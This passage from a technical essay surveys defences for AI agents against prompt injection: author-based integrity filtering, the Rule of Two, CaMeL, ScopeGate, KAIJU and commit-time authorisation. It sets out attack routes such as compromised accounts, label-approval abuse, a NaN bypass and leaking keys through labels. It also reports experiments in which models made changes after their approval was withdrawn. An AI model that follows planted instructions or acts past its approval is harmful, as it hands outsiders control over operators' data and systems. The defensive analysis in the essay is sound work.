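| Merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the main branch, whoever wrote them |
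| Approved | Content from owners, members, collaborators, trusted bots and users the operator lists; pull requests that don't come from a fork; everything in a private repository |
| Unapproved | Content from contributors and first-time contributors |
| None | Everything else, including content from accounts with no history in the project |
| Blocked | Content from accounts the operator has blocked |

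The operator chooses a minimum integrity level. A gateway between the agent and GitHub removes anything below that level before the model sees it, and logs what it removed. By default, the minimum is "approved" for public repositories, and private repositories have no minimum. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* argues that filters based on wording get harder to maintain because attackers rephrase their text or split it across fields.

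Filtering by author fails when the trusted account isn't the real source of the text. GitHub Next acknowledges that if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, everything the attacker posts from it counts as approved. The trusted list also includes Dependabot, which copies release notes that strangers wrote. In a private repository, an issue that a contact form creates from a customer's message would also pass the filter. Collaborators count as approved too, so the filter would probably have let through the comment in Jha's test, which came from a collaborator with only the triage role.

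Operators can let in individual items with an approval label. Adding a label such as "agent-approved" to an issue raises the issue to "approved", whoever wrote it. The label stays on when the author edits the issue, so the operator also needs a snapshot of the approved text. Anyone who can add the label can approve text, including a bot. If the labelling bot could add "agent-approved", a stranger who files a report might get the bot to approve it for every other agent in the project.

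The gateway filters only what the agent requests from GitHub, but the text of the event that started the run can arrive by another route. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes a cleaning step on that route that converts HTML tags, strips control characters, normalises look-alike letters and redacts links to sites outside an approved list. This removes several ways of hiding text but leaves a visible request intact. An operator can also exclude an author by checking the author's standing before the agent starts and skipping the run, as in GitHub's *Example* of a maintenance workflow.

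A signed task is stricter because it ties a principal's approval to exact wording. The maintainer's software computes a digest of the task, a short value that changes if any character changes, and signs it together with the repository, the permitted actions, an expiry time and a single-use number. The orchestrator computes the digest again just before it starts the agent. If the contractor on the Symphony board rewrote a signed ticket while it waited, the digests would differ and the orchestrator would not start the agent. Like a snapshot, a signature doesn't cover linked pages or prove that anyone read the text. Everyone who files tasks would also need a signing key, which would remove some of the convenience that made Symphony popular at OpenAI.

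For community triage like the labelling bot's, GitHub suggests the "unapproved" level, but that level would still hide reports from people with no history in the project, who file many of the bug reports. GitHub suggests "none" for work such as spam detection, and warns operators not to apply the results without review. The bot's maintainers have to choose between ignoring many honest reports and exposing the bot to hostile text.

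### Limiting the combination of powers

Even if hostile text gets into an agent's input, the operator can limit what the agent can do. In June 2025 Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can access private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. An outsider who steers such an agent can steal the data, and removing any one of the three capabilities prevents the theft.

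Meta introduced the Agents Rule of Two in October 2025, and Microsoft recommended it after its work on Claude Code Action. The rule is broader than the trifecta because it counts access to sensitive systems as well as private data, and any outside change as well as communication. Under the rule, an agent that needs all three powers shouldn't run unsupervised, which usually means a person has to approve its actions.

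The two tests give different answers for some versions of the labelling bot:

| What the bot can do | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Read new issues and set labels | Passes, because it has no private data | Passes, because it has no sensitive access |
| Read new issues and private security reports, and set labels | Passes only if labels can't carry information out | Fails |
| Read new issues and change the project's public code | Passes, because it has no private data | Fails if the code counts as a sensitive system |
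| Read new issues and private security reports, and post comments | Fails | Fails |

The trifecta concerns data theft, so it doesn't cover the bot that can change public code, even though an outsider could use that bot to plant a backdoor. The Rule of Two applies to this case if the operator recognises the code as sensitive.

Neither test measures how much damage is possible. A bot that can change one label and a bot that can close every issue in the project have the same combination of powers, and both pass.

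An operator can also appear to satisfy the Rule of Two by splitting the work between agents, as with the labelling bot and the fixing agent. The labelling bot has no sensitive access and the fixing agent seems to have no untrusted input, but together they give a stranger all three powers. The operator has to apply the rule to the whole chain unless something between the agents stops the stranger's text.

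### Tracking where data came from

Removing a capability can make an agent useless. For example, an assistant that reads email and sends files has to combine untrusted text with private data. Information-flow control allows this but tracks where each piece of data came from and restricts where it can go.

Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) built CaMeL on this idea, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Suppose the photographer asks her assistant to send her latest invoice to the address in Maria's last email. A system of this kind would work as follows:

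1. A planning model reads only her request and writes a short program: find Maria's last email, extract an address from it, find the invoice, and send the invoice to that address.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. The planning model never reads the email.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter gives the email to a second model that has no tools. This model must return a value of a set type, in this case an email address.
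4. The interpreter attaches a record to each value of where it came from and who may read it. Values computed from others inherit their records.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares these records with a policy. The policy might let an invoice go only to the client it names, and have the assistant ask the photographer about any other address.

A hostile instruction in the email can't add a step that deletes her files, because the program already exists when the second model reads the email. But the instruction may make the second model return the attacker's address, so the check in step 5 is still necessary.

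*KAIJU* (Guerin and Guerin, 2026) reports that CaMeL achieves provable guarantees on 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style work with planted instructions. Undefended agents also fail some AgentDojo tasks, so the protection accounts for less than the full 23-point shortfall. The guarantee comes from the interpreter's rules, so it doesn't depend on how well the models resist attacks. But it covers only what the policies forbid, and someone has to write a policy for each tool. Policies that often send decisions to the user also bring back the problems of human approval.

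The approach suits requests whose steps are clear before the agent reads anything. If a maintainer asks an agent to fix a bug that a stranger described in an issue, the useful steps depend on that description. The operator can let the description shape the plan, which gives up part of the protection, or limit the agent to a fixed set of steps. CaMeL also can't ensure that a summary is true, because the second model can pass on a false claim from a stranger's email in a value that breaks no rule. Guerin and Guerin write that CaMeL mainly restricts where data may go, whereas their own design limits which tools may run and how much they may change. They see the two as complementary.

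GitHub's author filter rests on a simpler form of information-flow control. GitHub Next cites the FIDES project as taking a similar approach. Every agent and every piece of content has two sets of tags. The secrecy tags S record which restricted sources the data came from, and the integrity tags I record how far it can be trusted. The rules are:

read allowed if S(item) ⊆ S(agent) and I(item) ⊇ I(agent)

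write allowed if S(target) ⊇ S(agent) and I(target) ⊆ I(agent)

For example, an agent with permission to read a private repository has that repository's tag in S(agent). A public issue has no secrecy tags, so the agent can't comment there under the rule for writing. Enforcing this rule would have stopped the leak in GitLost. GitHub Next says the product tracks secrecy tags but doesn't yet enforce them, so for now it can't prevent leaks between repositories. Operators can restrict which repositories an agent may read, but by default it can read every repository its token can open.

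The program that enforces the rules only compares sets of tags, whatever the tags mean. A separate component for each data source assigns the tags, so GitHub could add Jira as a source by writing one new component. Tag assignment is the weak point, because if the Jira component tagged a customer's message as a staff member's, the result would be unsafe even though the program compared the sets correctly. Untrusted tags also spread through every summary an agent builds on, as they do under the lowest-trust rule.

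### Permission for a tool and permission for a call

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, June 2026) examines what happens after a misled model issues a tool call. It covers the public code of three packages for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. All three let an operator choose which tools an agent has, but none checks by default whether the values in a call are allowed.

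The main test used a tool that changes the bank account receiving a merchant's payouts. Mellafe Zuvic replaced the output of a misled model with a fixed output that named an attacker's account. LangChain found the tool, passed it that account and recorded the change in a simulated payment system. A second test reproduced the gap in LlamaIndex. The Stripe finding comes only from reading the public code, and Stripe's servers may apply further checks.

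An operator who gives an agent this tool has agreed that payout accounts may sometimes change, but hasn't approved sending this merchant's money to this account. Checking the account number's format isn't enough, because a thief's account number can also have the right format. If no other program checks the value, the model's output determines which account gets the money, so whoever steers the model can choose the account.

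Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, is a short program between the model and the tools. It runs these checks in order and refuses the call if one fails or causes an error:

1. The operator's policy must list the tool.
2. Restricted values, such as the account or the customer, must be on the operator's list for that tool.
3. An amount of money must be a real number between zero and a ceiling.
4. Where the policy requires it, the call must carry a trusted key that identifies the transaction, so that the same payment can't easily go through twice.

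ScopeGate refused the payout change in the LangChain test. It also refused all 48 calls in a prepared set of attacks. An earlier version had let one through, in which the amount was NaN ("not a number"). Checking whether NaN is greater than a number always returns false, so the program never found the amount to be above the ceiling. In a further test, a model attacked ScopeGate for 40 rounds and received the reason for every refusal. All of the model's 29 unauthorised attempts failed.

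It is less certain how much ScopeGate would hinder honest users. It allowed all 10 harmless calls in the main test, but that result is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 26%. Somebody also has to maintain the lists. A business that pays new suppliers every week would have to add each one before the agent could pay it, and attackers would try to get their own accounts added.

The published procedure also checks each call separately. If the ceiling for a refund is €100 and an attacker gets an agent to issue 50 different refunds of €100 to an approved customer, every call may pass, even though the total is €5,000. An operator would need a running total to stop this. A list of approved customers also can't show which of them deserves a refund.

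Mellafe Zuvic insists that no part of the policy may come from a model's output, even indirectly. That would rule out the design that Xu and colleagues tested, in which a model turned the user's request into rules. Their design is useful because an operator can't write a rule in advance for every request. It is also harder to attack than this objection suggests, as long as the model that writes the rules sees only the user's own words. But the model can still misread those words, which can't happen with a list of rules written by a person.

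### Who sets the limit for a run

KAIJU, Guerin and Guerin's system, puts a gate in front of every tool call. A call must meet three conditions:

t ∈ S

I(t, p) ≤ min(σ, c)

C(t, p, u) = allow

Here t is the tool, p its parameters and u the user. S is the set of permitted tools. I is the impact of the call, which is 0 for reading, 1 for writing and 2 for deleting. The intent σ is the highest impact this run may have, and c is a separate cap for the tool. C is the response from an outside service that records who may use which resource. If the service doesn't respond, the gate blocks the call.

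The model may not set its own intent level, σ. Whatever starts the run sets it, for instance to 0 for a timer and 1 for a person. If the model could choose σ, a stranger who controlled the model could raise it to 2, and the limit would not stop them. In Guerin and Guerin's example, a user at level 1 asks the agent to delete a file, and the gate blocks the call because deletion is level 2.

These levels are coarse. Adding a label and pushing code are both writes, so a labelling bot running at level 1 could also push code if its tool list allowed it. The gate also estimates the impact of a shell command by matching patterns, and an attacker may find a harmful command that the patterns don't match.

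KAIJU tells the model only that a call failed, so that it can't learn the policy by testing it. Guerin and Guerin contrast this with Progent, which checks the values in each call and reports refusals to the agent, but they credit Progent with reducing attack success on AgentDojo to 0%. Secrecy may therefore matter less than they suggest. ScopeGate's attacker also failed, even though it was told why its calls were refused. KAIJU also has a model look for an alternative when a call fails, so a blocked request can lead to further attempts. The gate checks those attempts too, but making the policy exact is a better defence than keeping it secret.

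Guerin and Guerin measured KAIJU's speed and how many tasks it completed, but did not test it against attackers. They also note that nobody has formally verified the gate.

### Approval at the moment of the change

An approval can be valid when the agent reads it and out of date when the agent acts. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes commit-time authorisation, in which the service that makes a change checks the approval in the same indivisible step. A snapshot fixes what the agent reads, while this check concerns what the agent does. The service must find one complete justification, which contains:

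- a live approval that covers this exact change
- the facts the approval depended on, all still current
- confirmation that any earlier steps it required are complete
- a match between the approved and the requested target, operation and content
- confirmation that nobody has cancelled this line of work

These parts all have to belong to the same approval. Suppose approval 3 covers version 7 of a ticket. The ticket is now at version 8, and the owner has withdrawn approval 4, which covered that version. A program that checks each part separately could find that approval 3 is live and that version 8 is current, and accept the change even though no live approval covers version 8.

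Santos-Grueiro's experiments suggest that models often don't notice such changes. Each model had instructions to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held, and the owner then altered one of these during the task. Without a notice, GPT-5.6 Sol made an unauthorised change in 25 of 36 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. When the result of an earlier step included a notice, the figures fell to 1 and 0. These models were not under attack, and a stranger who controlled a model could make it ignore the notice. A service that checks the approval itself doesn't rely on the model noticing the change.

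In another test, agents fixed a bug and tried to publish the fix after the owner had silently withdrawn permission. When the publishing service checked only the state of the repository, the three strongest models published all 12 times. When it also checked the permission, none of the 12 attempts reached the production site. In 11 cases, the agent then published to a test site for which it had separate permission, as its instructions allowed.

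The selection program added less than a millisecond on average, so speed is not a serious obstacle. It is harder to identify every fact an approval depends on and to route every change through the check. If approvals and changes belong to different services, the approval service issues a signed, single-use grant that expires. Withdrawing the original approval doesn't cancel a grant already issued, so a short expiry is safer, but it makes more legitimate requests fail. Refusing an agent's next action also can't undo a disclosure it has already made, such as posting the contents of a private file in a public comment.

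### What a human approver has to see

The Rule of Two and most of these designs leave some decisions to a person. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published flaws from OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code, since fixed, in which an approval didn't properly cover what ran. In five, something changed after the approval, such as the contents of a script. In the other twelve, the product did something other than what the person had approved, even though nothing had changed. In one case it ran a command with arguments that the display had left out, and in others it ran the approved command in a different directory or on a different machine.

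An approver needs to see the complete command or change, including every value, where it will take effect, and the contents of any script it runs. The approver should also see who asked for it, since a request to remove a signature check looks different when it is labeled as coming from a stranger's comment. Ordinary software has to produce this display from the actual call, because a stranger who controls the model also controls any description the model writes.

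An approval has to stay attached to the call the person approved. LangChain's approval feature matches a person's answers to the waiting calls by their position in a list, and doesn't recheck outside conditions before running the calls. A signed, single-use grant for the exact change is safer.

It won't make people read more carefully, though. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and one request in 10,000 is hostile. The approver would see a hostile request about once every 50 days. Someone who approved everything would be right 99.99% of the time and might never learn of a mistake. Spending ten seconds on each request would take about 33 minutes a day and would rarely catch anything. Under these conditions, approval could easily become a habit.

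The easiest thing to change is the number of approval requests. Fixed rules can allow routine calls and refuse forbidden ones, leaving a person to decide only on changes that are rare and hard to reverse. The labelling bot shouldn't need approval to add a "documentation" label. Publishing a release is worth interrupting a maintainer for, and they are more likely to read such requests if they get only two a week.

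### Redesigning the triage bot

The labelling bot's maintainers should assume that strangers sometimes control its model. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) starts from a similar assumption. Agents in GitHub Agentic Workflows hold no secrets and can only ask for changes, which separate jobs then carry out. A redesigned bot could work like this:

1. A new issue starts the run. The harness takes the title and text from GitHub's record of the event, so later edits have no effect.
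2. A reading job gives this text to the model. The job has no secrets, no command line and no permission to change anything, and it shares no cache with other jobs. A separate program holds the key for the model service, and a firewall blocks other connections.
3. The model returns a single field, which must be "crash", "documentation", "security" or "unsure".
4. A short program with no model rejects any other output. It takes the issue's number from GitHub's record, never from the model.
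5. A writing job, which holds a token for changing issues, adds the label. It never reads the issue's text and has no function for removing labels.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs* describes settings that let an operator list the permitted labels, forbid others by pattern and cap the number of changes. GitHub checks the forbidden patterns first, so a forbidden label, such as one that approves text for other agents, stays blocked even if it also matches the permitted list. By default, the bot can label only the issue that started the run and can't create new labels. The operator should exclude the optional field in which the model explains its choice, because it would let free text through. Some reporting functions are always on, so the operator should check where their text goes.

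The short format isn't enough without the ban on secrets. A choice among four labels carries 2 bits of information. A random key of 40 letters and digits contains about 238 bits, so an attacker who could steer the model reliably could extract it through the labels on about 120 issues. Keeping secrets out of the reading job prevents this. GitHub warns that its proxy doesn't distinguish the agent from other code running in the same container, so the attacker might still use the model service at the maintainers' expense.

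GitHub also runs a security check between the agent and the writing jobs. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, the check uses the same AI engine as the agent by default, and nothing gets written if it finds a threat or itself fails. It may catch a leaked key in a long comment. But hostile text that fooled the agent could also fool the check, so the maintainers shouldn't rely on it to hold when a model is fooled. For a bot that outputs one of four words, the program in step 4 is a better safeguard.

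The redesign makes the bot slightly slower and less useful. According to GitHub, handling writes separately adds one extra job. The bot can no longer search old issues, so it can't point out similar crashes, but an instruction planted in an old issue can't affect a new one. The bot also can't explain its labels or correct a wrong one, so a maintainer has to do both.

An outside author can still do several things:

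- **Cause a wrong label.** A stranger can get "security" attached to a trivial report and waste a maintainer's time, or keep it off their own report. They can't change the label on anyone else's.
- **Prevent a label.** Text that makes the model refuse to answer leaves the issue unlabelled. The writing job can add "unsure" in such cases so that a person looks at it.
- **Use up resources.** GitHub's *Maintaining Repos with Agentic Workflows* notes that anyone can open an issue and so make the project pay for a run. A daily limit caps the bill, but an attacker can then fill the quota and delay honest reports.
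- **Mislead the next reader.** The issue stays on the page, where a maintainer or another agent may read it and believe what it claims.
- **Attack the software.** A flaw in the container, the firewall or the program that checks the output could give a stranger more than the design allows.

A wrong label does little harm as long as only people act on it. If the maintainers let the "crash" label start the agent that fixes bugs, a stranger who can get that label applied can start a run with access to the code. The maintainers would then have to give the fixing agent its own checks on who wrote the task and what the agent may change.
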